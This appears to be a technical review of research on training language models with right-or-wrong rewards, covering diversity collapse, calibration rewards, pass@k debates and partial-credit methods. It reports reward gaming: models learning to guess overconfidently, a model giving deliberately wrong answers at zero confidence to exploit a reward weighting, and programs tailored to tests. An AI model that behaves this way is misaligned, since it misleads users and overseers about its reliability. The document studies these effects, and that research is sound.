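Dymetman illustrates this with five possible answers, of which the first three are correct. The base model gives them probabilities of 0.10, 0.22, 0.18, 0.25 and 0.25, so it is right half the time. Removing the two wrong answers and rescaling the rest gives 0.20, 0.44 and 0.36, a distribution that Dymetman calls the filtered model. Of all policies that are always correct, the filtered model is the closest to the base model, with a KL divergence of 0.69, compared with 2.30 for a policy that always gives the first answer. As the KL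 penalty weakens, the best possible policy gets closer to the filtered model and is right 88% of the time at β = 0.5 and 99.3% at β = 0.2.

So far the penalty seems to preserve variety. But suppose the policy can't represent the filtered model and has to settle for something else. Dymetman compares two candidates:

- The first is right 93% of the time and keeps the three correct answers in their original proportions.
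- The second is right 98% of the time, but gives the third answer in 88% of cases and the other two correct answers in 5% each.

You would have to move 7% of the first model's probability to turn it into the filtered model, and 54% of the second's. The second has an expected reward 0.05 higher than the first and a KL divergence about 0.78 higher, so it scores higher whenever the penalty weight β is below about 0.064, despite its large loss of variety.

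Dymetman argues that language models are likely to face this choice. A model can memorize one correct answer just by making the right token likely at each position, but matching the filtered model requires it to coordinate its probabilities wherever correct answers diverge.

A second toy model shows the collapse. Its answers are sequences of three digits, each 0, 1 or 2, and a sequence is correct if the first digit equals the last. The policy chooses the third digit based only on the second, so it can't copy the first. Training put 97% of the probability on 000, 111 and 222 at β = 0.2, and 97% on 000 alone at β = 0.1. The filtered model gives about half its probability to the other six correct sequences. The same pattern appeared with eight different base models.

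This policy is much more limited than a language model, and Dymetman presents the argument as a qualitative prediction without a formal guarantee. However, a less restricted policy that could represent the filtered model also collapsed when trained with a weak penalty from the start. Starting from a solution found with a stronger penalty greatly reduced the problem, which suggests that weakening the penalty gradually may help. When a recipe omits the penalty, its objective doesn't favour any mix of correct answers over another, so the result depends on which answers the policy already favours and which ones it happens to sample.

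The main remedy Dymetman discusses is to train the policy directly toward the filtered model. The usual KL divergence, measured from the policy to the filtered model, can't do this because it is infinite if the policy gives any probability to a wrong answer. The divergence in the other direction is finite, and it grows when the policy gives too little probability to answers that the filtered model often gives. Dymetman reports that Kruszewski and colleagues, including Dymetman, tried a range of measures between the two directions and found a trade-off between being correct and covering many correct answers. Dymetman also reports that Li and colleagues improved both the success rate and the chance of at least one success in several attempts by changing the divergence.

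These methods need samples from the filtered model or a good approximation to it, and such samples are scarce on hard tasks. Coverage can also greatly reduce correctness. In the three-digit example, the policy that best covered the filtered model was right only 39% of the time, barely better than the base model's 35%.

A graded reward may not preserve variety either. Dymetman notes that if one answer scores above all others, the policy with the highest expected reward always gives that answer. But the score determines which answer that is, whereas a binary reward can leave the policy with an arbitrary one.

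### Why guessing pays

If a grader gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for everything else, a model with a 1% chance of guessing correctly gets an expected reward of 0.01 if it guesses and 0 if it says it doesn't know. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) prove in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that abstaining is never a model's best choice under this kind of grading, whatever the model believes about the right answer.

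Their main concern is benchmarks, where the same rule can make a less reliable model look better. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini scored slightly higher than GPT-5-mini. But o4-mini answered almost every question and got more than three quarters of them wrong, while GPT-5-mini often abstained and made far fewer errors.

Training pushes the model to guess because it occasionally rewards a lucky guess. When only one guess in a group is correct, it gets a large positive advantage, while wrong guesses and abstentions all get the same small negative one. The model rarely gets this reward on questions it almost always gets wrong, so it would be slow to stop abstaining on them.

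Ma and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model with a binary reward and found that its average confidence on AIME problems rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. A measure of overconfidence also rose, from 0.312 to 0.362, even though the model was getting better at mathematics.

The effect on calibration, or how well confidence matches accuracy, is less uniform. The usual measure, expected calibration error, groups answers by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) found that training on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several texts, reduced this error on HotpotQA from 0.53 to 0.37. Accuracy had risen from 39.7% to 63.0%, so a model that was nearly always confident was right more often. On six other tests, where accuracy hardly changed, the error rose from 0.40 to 0.46. In both cases, the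 trained model's confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones no better than chance.

One way to discourage guessing is to penalize errors. Kalai and colleagues propose a score of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer, where t is a confidence threshold. At t = 0.75 the penalty is 3, so if a model has probability p of being right, its expected score from answering is p − 3(1 − p), which is positive only if p is above 0.75. They also propose stating the rule in the prompt, so that a model can guess when the penalty is low and abstain when it is high.

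They tested this on four leading models of late 2025, with a precaution that has the model answer twice and abstain if the answers disagree. Under ordinary scoring, the precaution lowered the accuracy of Google's Gemini 3 Pro from 71% to 61%. With a stated penalty of 1, it raised the model's score from 0.46 to 0.55. Without the precaution, all four models scored below zero when the penalty was 3 or 9, so they would have done better by never answering. Stating the penalty in the prompt was therefore not enough to make them abstain often enough.

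### A reward for honest confidence

A fixed penalty forces the developer to choose a threshold. Damani and colleagues avoid this by asking the model to state its confidence along with its answer. Their method, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), uses this reward:

reward = correct − (q − correct)²

Here "correct" is 1 or 0, and q is the stated confidence, between 0 and 1. At full confidence, a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns −1. At zero confidence, both earn 0.

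Suppose the answer's true chance of being correct is p. The expected squared error is p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q², which simplifies to p − 2pq + q². Subtracting this from the expected correctness, p, gives

expected reward = 2pq − q² = p² − (q − p)²

The second term penalizes misstating the chance of success and is zero when q = p. The expected reward is then p², which increases with p, so the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be correct. An answer with a 1% chance of being correct has an expected reward of 0.0001 if the model states 1% confidence, but about −0.79 if it states 90%.

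If the squared error counts double in the reward, a model that states its confidence p honestly earns 2p² − p on average, which is negative whenever p is below one half. The model can then do better by giving an answer that is sure to be wrong and stating zero confidence, which earns 0. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) observed this behaviour in a 3-billion-parameter model in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*. They tested it on a version of HotpotQA with some of the source texts removed. Compared with a plain binary reward, doubling the squared error cut accuracy from 21.0% to 9.6% on hard questions and from 62.7% to 53.0% on easy ones. Accuracy fell to almost zero on one mathematics dataset but hardly changed on another. With RLCR's own weighting, the model lost at most about two points on any dataset.

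Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on either HotpotQA or mathematics, once with the binary reward and once with RLCR:

| Training and test | Accuracy, binary | Accuracy, RLCR | Calibration error, binary | Calibration error, RLCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, tested on HotpotQA | 63.0% | 62.1% | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| HotpotQA, six other tests | 53.9% | 56.2% | 0.46 | 0.21 |
| Mathematics, tested on mathematics | 72.9% | 72.7% | 0.26 | 0.10 |
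| Mathematics, five other tests | 52.5% | 50.9% | 0.49 | 0.25 |

RLCR greatly improved calibration with little or no loss of accuracy, though it was still poorly calibrated on unfamiliar subjects. Most of the gain came from the reward. Prompting the binary-trained model to analyse its own uncertainty lowered its calibration error on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34, while the RLCR model had an error of 0.09 even without that analysis.

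A separate classifier, trained to predict whether the binary-trained model was right, did nearly as well as RLCR on familiar questions. Its calibration error was 0.07 on HotpotQA and 0.10 on mathematics, where it also distinguished right answers from wrong ones better than RLCR did. But it was usually worse on other subjects, and it requires running a second large model.

### What later experiments found

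Researchers who have rerun RLCR disagree about whether it reduces accuracy. Ma and colleagues found that it did on the 2024 AIME. Their explanation is that in an overconfident model, updates that make correct answers more likely also tend to raise confidence, while good calibration requires lowering it. This is compatible with the formula above, which shows that the best possible policy is both accurate and calibrated but doesn't guarantee that training will reach it easily.

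GRPO's credit assignment may add to the problem. If every rollout in a group is wrong, RLCR gives the least confident one the highest reward. Because GRPO credits the whole rollout, training reinforces the faulty reasoning along with the lower confidence. Ma and colleagues' method rewards the reasoning and the stated confidence separately. On five mathematics benchmarks, it matched the accuracy of the binary reward and beat RLCR by 4.3%.

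Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, got a different result with the same 8-billion-parameter model. Their RLCR run averaged 65.3% on mathematics, compared with 64.2% for the binary reward and 64.7% for Ma and colleagues' method. The two groups used different training recipes, so any loss of accuracy probably depends on training details.

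Wang and colleagues found a more basic weakness: a policy learns only from the confidence values it states. Before reinforcement learning, the three models they examined stated confidence below 0.5 in fewer than 5% of responses, even though many of their answers were wrong. RLCR reduced the average calibration error, but the model kept using a few high values. Its accuracy was 39.1% lower on a hard mathematics test than on an easier one, while its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

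*From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) reports that a reward like RLCR's failed to calibrate a 14-billion-parameter model. The model's average confidence stayed between 0.91 and 0.93 for 437 training steps, while its accuracy varied between 69% and 81%. The researchers had tuned these runs only lightly.

Wang and colleagues therefore first train the model by imitation to use the whole range of confidence values. They sample 50 answers per question and give each answer a target confidence halfway between the question's success rate and the answer's score of 0 or 1. The model learns to state low confidence after wrong answers without learning to imitate the reasoning behind them. Adding this stage before RLCR cut the calibration error from 0.145 to 0.086 on mathematics and from 0.312 to 0.182 on other subjects, and accuracy rose slightly. *RL-ARC* (2026) builds on the same reward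 but also uses confidence that the model states during its reasoning.

### How much a binary verifier can still support

RLCR supports the use of binary verifiers because it is good evidence that developers can repair these losses without a finer grader. The verifier still outputs only 0 or 1, so it need not take more resources to run or become easier to fool. The reward takes many values because the model outputs a confidence score, but that score is only as trustworthy as the verifier. If a verifier rejects correct answers, the model learns to assign them low confidence, and Tan and colleagues warn that grading errors can distort confidence in this way.

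Tan and colleagues also show how this repair relates to error penalties. Suppose we score each response under Kalai and colleagues' rule at every threshold from 0 to 1, and count a stated confidence of 0.7 as answering at every threshold below 0.7 and abstaining at the rest. Averaging the scores with a weight of 2(1 − t) at each threshold t gives exactly RLCR's reward, so the simple penalties together reward a precise statement of confidence.

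The same trick can recover differences in quality. If the developer draws the pass mark at random between 0 and 1 for each group of circuits, a design of quality 0.7 passes 70% of the time and one of quality 0.9 passes 90%. The average reward then equals the quality, and the better design never scores below the worse one in the same group. But this requires a grader that can apply any pass mark, such as a simulator that measures speed, and a developer with such a grader could use the measurement itself as the reward.

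When a binary reward uses a single fixed pass mark, any two designs that pass get the same reward, and changing the KL penalty or adding a confidence score can't show which is better. Even perfectly calibrated confidence would only predict whether a design passes.

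## Whether right-or-wrong rewards can teach abilities the base model lacks

A binary reward can't directly teach a solution that the policy never produces, though training on other problems might enable the policy to produce it. Researchers disagree about how much this helps.

Part of the disagreement is over what counts as a new ability. A language model gives almost every possible answer some probability above zero, so a solution can be extremely rare without being impossible. Anyone who says a base model lacks an ability has to choose how many failed attempts are enough to show it.

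### The pass@k dispute

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, argued that RLVR only makes a model's existing solutions likelier. Their main evidence was pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts is correct. For a single problem with success rate p,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Models trained by RLVR beat their base models when the number of attempts, k, was small, but the base models caught up as k grew and often overtook them. The base models could also produce the lines of reasoning that the trained models used. Six RLVR algorithms gave similar results, and all fell well short of what the base model could do with enough attempts. Distillation, by contrast, could give a model new ways of reasoning from its teacher.

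Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, found the same crossover when they trained a 7-billion-parameter model with GRPO. These are its scores on the 2025 AIME:

| Attempts per problem (k) | Base model | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.4% | 10.8% |
| 8 | 20.9% | 22.6% |
| 16 | 26.4% | 26.3% |
| 64 | 36.9% | 36.2% |
| 256 | 53.3% | 46.7% |

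The test has only 30 problems, so the last row compares 16 solved problems with 14. On a set of 500 easier problems, training also raised the single-attempt score, from 64.5% to 77.5%, and lowered the 256-attempt score, from 96.2% to 93.0%.

Both changes can happen at once if training makes some problems easier for the model and others harder. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains the crossover this way. Suppose a base model solves one problem 50% of the time and another 2% of the time, and training changes these rates to 95% and 0.1%. The average pass@1 rises from 26% to 48%, but the average pass@256 falls from 99.7% to 61%. The loss of variety that Dymetman describes could have this effect if the style of solution that survives training suits the first problem but not the second.

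Large values of k can also overstate the base model's ability. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a model guessing at random would have a 23% chance of getting the right answer in 256 attempts and a 64% chance in 1,024, the number at which Yue and colleagues reported a decline on AIME. A high pass@k is good evidence of ability only if at least some of the correct answers come with sound reasoning.

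### Problems that became solvable during training

Chen and colleagues accept that pass@k falls at large k but argue that the model may still have learned something new. They trained their model on about 7,500 mathematics problems for 20 passes and tested it throughout on 976 problems from three other benchmarks. The base model had failed 265 of these in all 256 attempts. After two passes, the trained model solved 70 of the 265 at least once. By the end of training, it solved only 38 of them and failed 152 of the 711 problems that the base model had solved.

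Chance could explain many of the gains. If a problem's success rate never changed and the two sets of 256 attempts produced one correct answer between them, that answer would be equally likely to fall in either set, and in the second it would look like a new ability. With five correct answers, the chance that all of them fall in the second set is 3%. Of the 70 early gains, 43 rested on a single correct answer and three on five or more. Of the 38 gains at the end, three rested on five or more. Chance is less likely to explain the losses, since the base model had solved 32 of the 152 lost problems at least five times. However, 68 of the 265 problems were solved at two or more consecutive checkpoints, which a single lucky answer can't explain. The data support some real gains, but fewer than the headline count.

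Chen and colleagues also attribute the losses to training on problems the model can already solve. A problem solved in one of eight rollouts has an estimated success rate of one in eight, which already puts pass@256 at almost exactly 1. More training on it can make the model more reliable but can barely raise pass@256, and it narrows the range of answers. They therefore trained a version only on problems with no success in eight rollouts. Plain GRPO would learn nothing from these groups, but their algorithm gives each wrong answer a reward of −1 without subtracting the group's mean. This pushes the policy away from the failures and leaves more probability for everything else. The resulting model's pass@256 was higher than the base model's on both benchmarks they examined.

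Their full method gives most of the weight to such problems. At 256 attempts, it beat the base model by ten points on AIME, which is three problems, and by less than half a point on two other benchmarks, and it tied on the fourth. Each result comes from one training run. The base model may also be able to solve a problem that it fails eight times. If it has a 90% chance of solving a problem in 256 attempts, it still has a 93% chance of failing eight times in a row. Much of the gain may therefore come from making the base model's rare correct solutions more common.

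### Combining steps the model already knows

A long problem requires every step to succeed, so making each step more reliable can greatly raise the chance of solving the whole problem. With five independent steps, raising the success rate of each from 30% to 70% raises the success rate on the whole problem from 0.24% to 17%. Wang and colleagues call this a new ability, because the model can now solve in a handful of attempts a problem it nearly always failed before.

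They tested the idea with invented systems of algebra, so that a model could not have seen the rules in pretraining. They trained models from three families with GRPO on single operations only, then tested them on problems that chained two to five operations. After training, the models could solve some problems that they had previously failed in all 128 attempts. The product of the success rates on the separate steps predicted success on the whole problem well, with correlations between 0.69 and 0.96. Some skills got worse, including some single operations, because training maximizes the average reward and can weaken one skill to improve another.

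Both sides can cite this result. The models learned no operation they couldn't already perform sometimes, and a model that solves a problem 0.24% of the time has a 73% chance of failing 128 times in a row, so the failures don't prove that the base model was incapable. In practice, though, a user limited to eight attempts has gained something the base model couldn't provide.

Whether training chooses the right steps is a further question, because a binary reward covers only the final answer. Barzilai, Wolf and Basri (2026), in *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?*, analyse a simplified model that already has every skill it needs and has to learn which one to use at each point. For any step, they compare two probabilities:

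advantage ratio = chance of success if the model takes the step ÷ chance of success if it doesn't

Training makes the step more common if the ratio is above 1 and less common if it is below 1. If the right steps have a clear enough advantage throughout, the model learns the correct sequence, and the number of updates it needs grows with the square of the sequence's length.

A weak base model can push the ratio below 1. Suppose a model succeeds in only 5% of the attempts where it starts a proof correctly, while a crude shortcut reaches the right answer 20% of the time. The ratio for the correct start is 0.25, so training steers the model away from the correct start and toward the wrong method, even though the model receives rewards regularly.

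### The base model barrier

Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026), in *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*, prove a limit on what outcome rewards can achieve. If the base model gives the correct response with probability α, the number of times training must consult the reward to bring the error rate down to ε is roughly

(1/α + 1/ε) ÷ γ²

where γ measures how clearly the model's features separate correct tokens from incorrect ones. At α = 0.01 the first term is only 100. But a response of N tokens, each chosen from k possibilities, has a probability of 1/k^N under random guessing. With ten possible tokens and a response of 20 tokens, a model no better than chance would need on the order of 10^20 checks.

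The proof extends this from one prompt to a whole collection by ranking the prompts according to the base model's probability of answering each correctly. For a target error rate of 5%, the prompt that matters is the one 5% of the way up from the bottom. Training is practical if the base model has a reasonable chance of answering that prompt correctly. If it is only guessing, the amount of training needed can grow exponentially with the length of the response. This limit is called the base model barrier, and in the worst case no other algorithm that relies on the same base model and outcome reward can avoid it.

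The proof makes strong assumptions:

- Training adjusts only the last layer of the model, and its internal features stay fixed.
- Each prompt has exactly one correct response, token for token.
- Some setting of the last layer would get every token right by a margin of at least γ.

Real problems usually have many acceptable solutions, which raises the chance of finding one. Training also changes a model's internal features. A worst-case theorem concerns the least helpful set of problems, so practice on easy problems could still help with hard ones in other sets.

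A process reward removes the need for an exponential number of checks. If the reward shows after each token whether the response is still correct, the learner can try the possibilities for one token at a time, and the worst case falls from about k^N checks to about N × k, or from 10^20 to 200 in the example above. But this works because the reward already contains the solution, which the learner can look up token by token.

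In a small synthetic test, the base model's probability of the correct 128-token response was below one in a trillion for four of 32 prompt types. Outcome rewards left these four at zero, while process rewards raised their average.

### Milestones on one AIME problem

Clay and colleagues at the University of Washington compared the two kinds of reward on a real mathematics problem. The task is to count the pairs of integers x and y between −100 and 100 that satisfy 12x² − xy − 6y² = 0. The left side factors into (3x + 2y)(4x − 3y). The first factor is zero for 67 pairs and the second for 51. Both counts include (0, 0), so the answer is 67 + 51 − 1 = 117.

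The binary reward gave one point for 117 and nothing for any other answer. For the milestone reward, a 32-billion-parameter judge model read each finished attempt and gave credit for up to five steps: 0.05 for setting up the factorization, 0.05 for the relations between x and y, 0.10 for applying the limits of ±100, 0.15 for counting one list of pairs and 0.25 for removing the duplicate. The answer 117 scored 1, and the near miss 118 scored 0.6. Later steps earned more credit to discourage the policy from stopping at a partial score. Attempts that went round in circles or left out the final answer box lost points.

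The researchers started from three versions of a 7-billion-parameter model and measured how often each gave the right answer in 128 attempts:

| Starting model | Before reinforcement learning | Binary reward | Milestone reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 3.9% | 10.2% | 92.2% |
| Model first trained on the correct answer | 26.6% | 85.9% | 86.7% |
| Model first trained to avoid the correct answer | 0% | 0% | 0% |

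The model in the last row may have learned nearly the whole solution, even though it still did not answer 117. Its average score under the milestone reward rose to about 0.6, which an attempt earns either by completing all five steps without giving the right answer or by answering 118.

Clay and colleagues found that milestone rewards made a rare solution common far faster than the binary reward did. They conclude, contrary to Yue and colleagues, that a dense and accurate reward can teach behaviour that the base model almost never shows, but their results don't support a claim that broad. A model with a 3.9% success rate has a 99% chance of solving the problem at least once in 128 attempts, so by the pass@k standard it already had the ability. None of the models that started at zero learned to give the exact target. In the film-quotation task, an 8-billion-parameter model that had never produced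 the line in 10,000 samples stayed at zero even when the reward was edit distance.

With more training, the binary reward might also have caught up. Another 7-billion-parameter model trained with a binary reward started at 3.5% on the film quotation, made no progress for about 40 updates and then reached 99.9%. Binary rewards therefore do not always fail when the starting success rate is below 3 or 4%.

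The experiment also used only one problem, for both training and testing, so a high score doesn't show that a model could solve a similar equation. The researchers wrote the milestones from the problem's known solution, which would be slow to do for thousands of problems and impossible for an unsolved one.

### What random rewards can do

A rise in test scores after training doesn't prove that the reward taught anything. Shao and colleagues reported in 2025 that Qwen models improved at mathematics even when the reward was random. Clay and colleagues repeated this by rewarding every answer with a random number between 0 and 1. A Qwen model trained this way on 100 mathematics problems improved on two mathematics tests. When trained on 10,000 general chat prompts instead, it barely improved on one test and got worse on the other.

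OLMo 3, another open model, did not improve. After training on 100 mathematics prompts, its score on GSM8K fell from 86% to about 32%, while its scores on general knowledge and following instructions fell by only two or three points. With 10,000 prompts covering mathematics, programming and instructions, all three abilities collapsed after about 400 updates.

According to the researchers, the answers a model gives most often also collect the most rewards by chance. Repetition on a narrow set of prompts can strengthen the model's usual answer, whether it is right or wrong. On average, a random reward makes no answer more or less likely, so the drift must come from chance or from details of the algorithm such as clipping. The Qwen comparison changed the subject of the prompts as well as their number, so it can't show that breadth alone made the difference. It does show why a Qwen model's gain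 in mathematics is weak evidence of a new ability unless the experiment includes a random-reward control.

### When every attempt fails

In *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, Prakash and Buvanesh (2025) studied a task that their model never solved at the start. The prompt lists the connections in a star-shaped graph with ten branches of ten nodes each, and the model has to give the path from the centre to a named endpoint. The task needs no outside knowledge, and the researchers could make it easier by shrinking the graph.

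The researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model by four methods. One was GRPO without the division by the standard deviation. Two others, VinePPO and Rewarding Progress, add scores for individual steps. The fourth encourages variety by rewarding the model for getting at least one of several attempts right. All four worked on a graph with three branches of three nodes, where the model began with a success rate of about 20%. On the large graph, the success rate stayed at zero with all four, even though VinePPO and Rewarding Progress trained for about five times as long as the other two.

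The step scores failed because they depend on the policy sometimes succeeding. VinePPO has the policy finish the solution several times from a given point and records how often it succeeds. A step's score is the success rate after the step minus the rate before it. If every continuation fails, the score is 0 − 0 = 0, however good the step was. On this task, the step scores therefore gave no more information than the binary reward.

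Rewarding Progress can use a different model to finish the solutions. Prakash and Buvanesh tried two models that solved the large graph about 65% and 85% of the time, and around half or more of the steps then got nonzero scores. The policy still learned nothing and often filled its answers with repeated characters. They suspect that the two models were too unlike the policy, since a step that is useful to a model that knows how to search a graph can be useless to one that doesn't.

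What worked was adding easier graphs to the training data and keeping the binary reward. The choice of graphs mattered:

| Graphs added to the hard ones | Hard graphs solved? | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Five branches of five nodes | Yes | A search that carried over |
| Two branches of five nodes | No | To check only two branches |
| Five branches of two nodes | No | To look up a single connection |
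| All three kinds | Yes | A search that carried over |

A suitable example must be easy enough for the model to solve sometimes, but hard enough to need the same method as the target. It is hard to know in advance which examples qualify, so the researchers recommend including every available level of difficulty. They tested only one small model on one artificial task, so the approach may not work for ordinary mathematics or programming.

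These failures are consistent with the Washington results, even though one study found step credit useless and the other found it very effective, because the credit came from different sources. VinePPO calculates its scores from the policy's own successes, so the scores are zero when the policy never succeeds. The AIME milestones came from people who knew the solution, so a failed attempt could earn credit for a correct factorization even if no attempt ever reached 117. The process reward in the base model barrier also brings in outside knowledge. So does partial credit from a program's tests, which the DELTA experiments in the next section use.

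### Starting from part of a solution

Outside knowledge can also go into the prompt while the reward stays binary. In *POPE*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) collected 256 hard mathematics problems that a 4-billion-parameter model had failed in all 128 attempts. For each problem, they cut off a written solution at several evenly spaced points and found the shortest opening from which the model solved the problem at least once. If none worked, they used a random opening shorter than a quarter of the solution.

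Half the training prompts contained only the problem. The other half added the opening of the solution and an instruction to study it and carry on. The model never trained on imitating the opening, only on what it wrote itself, and the researchers then tested it on the problems without any help. They also mixed in easy problems to see how these affected the hard ones. The table gives pass@1 followed by pass@16 on the hard problems:

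| Training problems | Without partial solutions | With partial solutions |
|---|---|---|
| 256 hard | 13.6%, 32.9% | 15.5%, 42.5% |
| 256 hard and 256 easy | 8.2%, 23.8% | 14.3%, 38.9% |
| 256 hard and 1,000 easy | 2.2%, 25.1% | 14.0%, 36.4% |

The base model scored 0.6% and 7.4%, so some of the problems selected for 128 failed attempts were still solvable. Ordinary reinforcement learning on the hard problems produced much of the improvement by itself. In that setting, partial solutions added little to pass@1 but nearly ten points to pass@16, so the model could solve more of the problems at least occasionally. These scores are on the training problems. On HMMT 2025, a separate competition, partial solutions raised pass@1 from 31.0% to 37.8%.

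Qu and colleagues think practice with partial solutions also helps a model solve problems without them, because reasoning models often revisit earlier steps. When given the opening of a solution, the model restates and rechecks it, and so practises reasoning close to what it would need when starting alone. To test this explanation, they forbade the model to repeat or refer to the opening. The model then did better on prompts that included an opening and worse on prompts that didn't, as their explanation predicts.

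Imitating the full written solutions left the model at only 2.0% on the hard problems and cut its AIME 2025 score from 48.1% to 33.9%, probably because their style was very different from the model's own reasoning.

Easy problems did harm here, but in the graph experiments only easy examples worked. The most likely explanation is that the easy and hard problems were more alike in the graph experiments. A search through five branches uses the same procedure as a search through ten, but an easy algebra problem may not help a model learn a hard geometry problem. In a test with just two problems, Qu and colleagues found that an unrelated easy problem greatly slowed learning on the hard one, while a related problem of the same difficulty as the easy one did much less harm. They attribute the slowdown to interference, in which the policy concentrates on problems that already bring rewards and those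 updates slow progress on the rest. Adding easy problems is therefore risky unless they use the method that the hard ones need.

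## Partial credit for the finished answer

Programming problems usually come with a set of tests, and most failed programs pass some of them. Using the test pass rate as the reward gives these programs partial credit. Unlike milestones and partial solutions, the tests usually exist already.

Suppose the policy writes four programs for a hard problem, and they pass 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of the tests. A binary reward gives all four a zero, so GRPO makes no update. If the reward is the test pass rate, the mean is 0.5, the standard deviation is about 0.22, and the advantages are −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34.

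Whether this update helps depends on how the programs work. The one that passes 80% of the tests might try every possibility in turn, which works on small inputs but runs out of time on large ones, while the one that passes 20% might use the right algorithm with one wrong index. Training would then push the policy hardest toward the brute-force program and hardest away from the one that needs only a single correction.

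The problem remains even when the group contains a correct program. If the pass rates are 0.2, 0.4, 0.8 and 1, the binary reward gives the correct program an advantage of 1.73 and each of the others −0.58. Using the test pass rate as the reward gives advantages of −1.26, −0.63, 0.63 and 1.26, so training still reinforces the brute-force program, which passes 0.8 of the tests, and reinforces the correct program less than it would with the binary reward.

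### A puzzle where partial credit got training started

The best evidence for the test pass rate comes from a set of puzzles designed to be unfamiliar to language models. *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark called DELTA, based partly on Manufactoria, a 2010 browser game in which players design factories that sort robots. Each robot carries a string of coloured tape. A factory can remove a colour from the front of the string, add one to the end, and route the robot according to what it finds. The researchers replaced the game's pictures with their own small programming language and wrote new puzzles for it. In the HAS family, which they studied most closely, a factory must accept a robot only if its tape contains a given pattern, such as green, green, red, blue, blue.

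A 4-billion-parameter model had a pass@128 of zero on these puzzles. With 100 test puzzles, that means about 12,800 attempts without a success. The researchers trained it by GRPO on 742 other HAS puzzles, using 48 puzzles per step and 16 rollouts for each, and compared three rewards:

- With the binary reward, the model made no progress.
- With the test pass rate, it improved for about 100 steps and then stalled, with fewer than one rollout in 10,000 fully correct.
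- With the test pass rate first and the binary reward afterwards, fewer than 1% of rollouts were correct for about 450 more steps. The rate then shot up to nearly 100%.

The first stage may not have had to teach the model much. If one rollout in 10,000 was correct at the switch to the binary reward, training with 768 rollouts per step would produce a success about every 13 steps, which the binary reward could then reinforce. Sun and colleagues call the sudden rise "grokking", a term for abrupt improvement after long training with little visible progress. Saving successful rollouts and adding them to later groups made the rise happen earlier.

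The model went from no successes on the whole family to solving test puzzles it hadn't trained on, which is stronger evidence of a new ability than a single problem that goes unsolved in 128 attempts. But the method failed on a harder family, PREPEND, where the test pass rate rose a little and levelled off, and the model never wrote a fully correct program.

The right kind of easier puzzle could replace the first stage. Practice on pattern-matching puzzles led to near-complete success on HAS, but practice on equally difficult number-comparison puzzles did not. Similarly, only some of the easier graphs helped in the zero-reward study.

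### Ordinary programming problems

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*, compared the two rewards on competitive programming problems. They trained three models on 3,521 problems and tested them on 403 others. All three used GRPO, and one also used RLOO, an algorithm that compares each rollout with the average of the others in its group and doesn't divide by the standard deviation. Only the reward changed within each pair of runs:

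| Model and algorithm | Pass@1, binary | Pass@1, test pass rate | Pass@16, binary | Pass@16, test pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, GRPO | 40.6% | 40.9% | 57.6% | 55.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, RLOO | 41.0% | 40.8% | 58.8% | 57.1% |
| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | 46.4% | 44.2% | 59.1% | 56.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, GRPO | 22.9% | 22.8% | 30.5% | 28.8% |

In the first pair of runs, the test pass rate led to faster early progress, but the binary reward caught up. The early lead was smaller with RLOO. Li and colleagues suggest that GRPO's division by the standard deviation amplifies the differences among failures when correct programs are rare.

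Training on the test pass rate led to a lower final pass@16 than binary training in all four comparisons, but the differences are small. In the first pair, 15 test problems were solved only after binary training and eight only after training on the test pass rate. A split at least that uneven would happen by chance about one time in five. The results are therefore better evidence that partial credit didn't help than that it did harm.

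Partial credit could still make a few hard problems solvable without noticeably changing the average. To check, Li and colleagues compared the two runs on every training problem, counting a problem as solved if any sampled program passed all its tests. Both runs solved 2,650 problems and both failed 774, so their results matched on 97% of problems. Of the remaining 97 problems, each run solved about half.

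They also tried training on the test pass rate for the first 256 steps and on the binary reward for the remaining 512, much as in DELTA. This model scored 40.6% on pass@1 and 57.8% on pass@16, about the same as with the binary reward alone. Giving harder tests more weight produced 40.4% on pass@1 and 55.3% on pass@16.

### Why the extra scores didn't help

The test pass rate did make the reward finer-grained. Among groups whose scores varied, 77.5% had at least three different scores. Li and colleagues therefore looked at the direction of the updates.

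They took 392 problems for which all 16 of the policy's rollouts were incorrect and used a stronger model to find a correct program for each. One small update from the 16 failures hardly changed the correct program's probability. Separate updates from single rollouts raised it in some cases and lowered it in others, so the effects largely cancelled when combined.

For comparison, the researchers added a rewritten version of the correct program to each group, and the update then made the original noticeably more likely. An increase was easier to get in this comparison because the added program closely resembles the one whose probability they measured. The result suggests that updates from failures had little useful direction, but those updates might have made a different correct program more likely, which this test would miss.

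In a second analysis, a language model compared each failed program with the correct program and classified its error. Li and colleagues called a failure helpful if it was close to the correct program and needed only a small fix, and harmful if it used the wrong algorithm, was too slow or seemed tailored to the tests. Of the 318 groups that contained both kinds, 116 (36.5%) had a harmful program that passed more tests than any helpful one. In 57.4% of all 392 groups, at least one harmful program had a positive advantage while a helpful one had a negative advantage.

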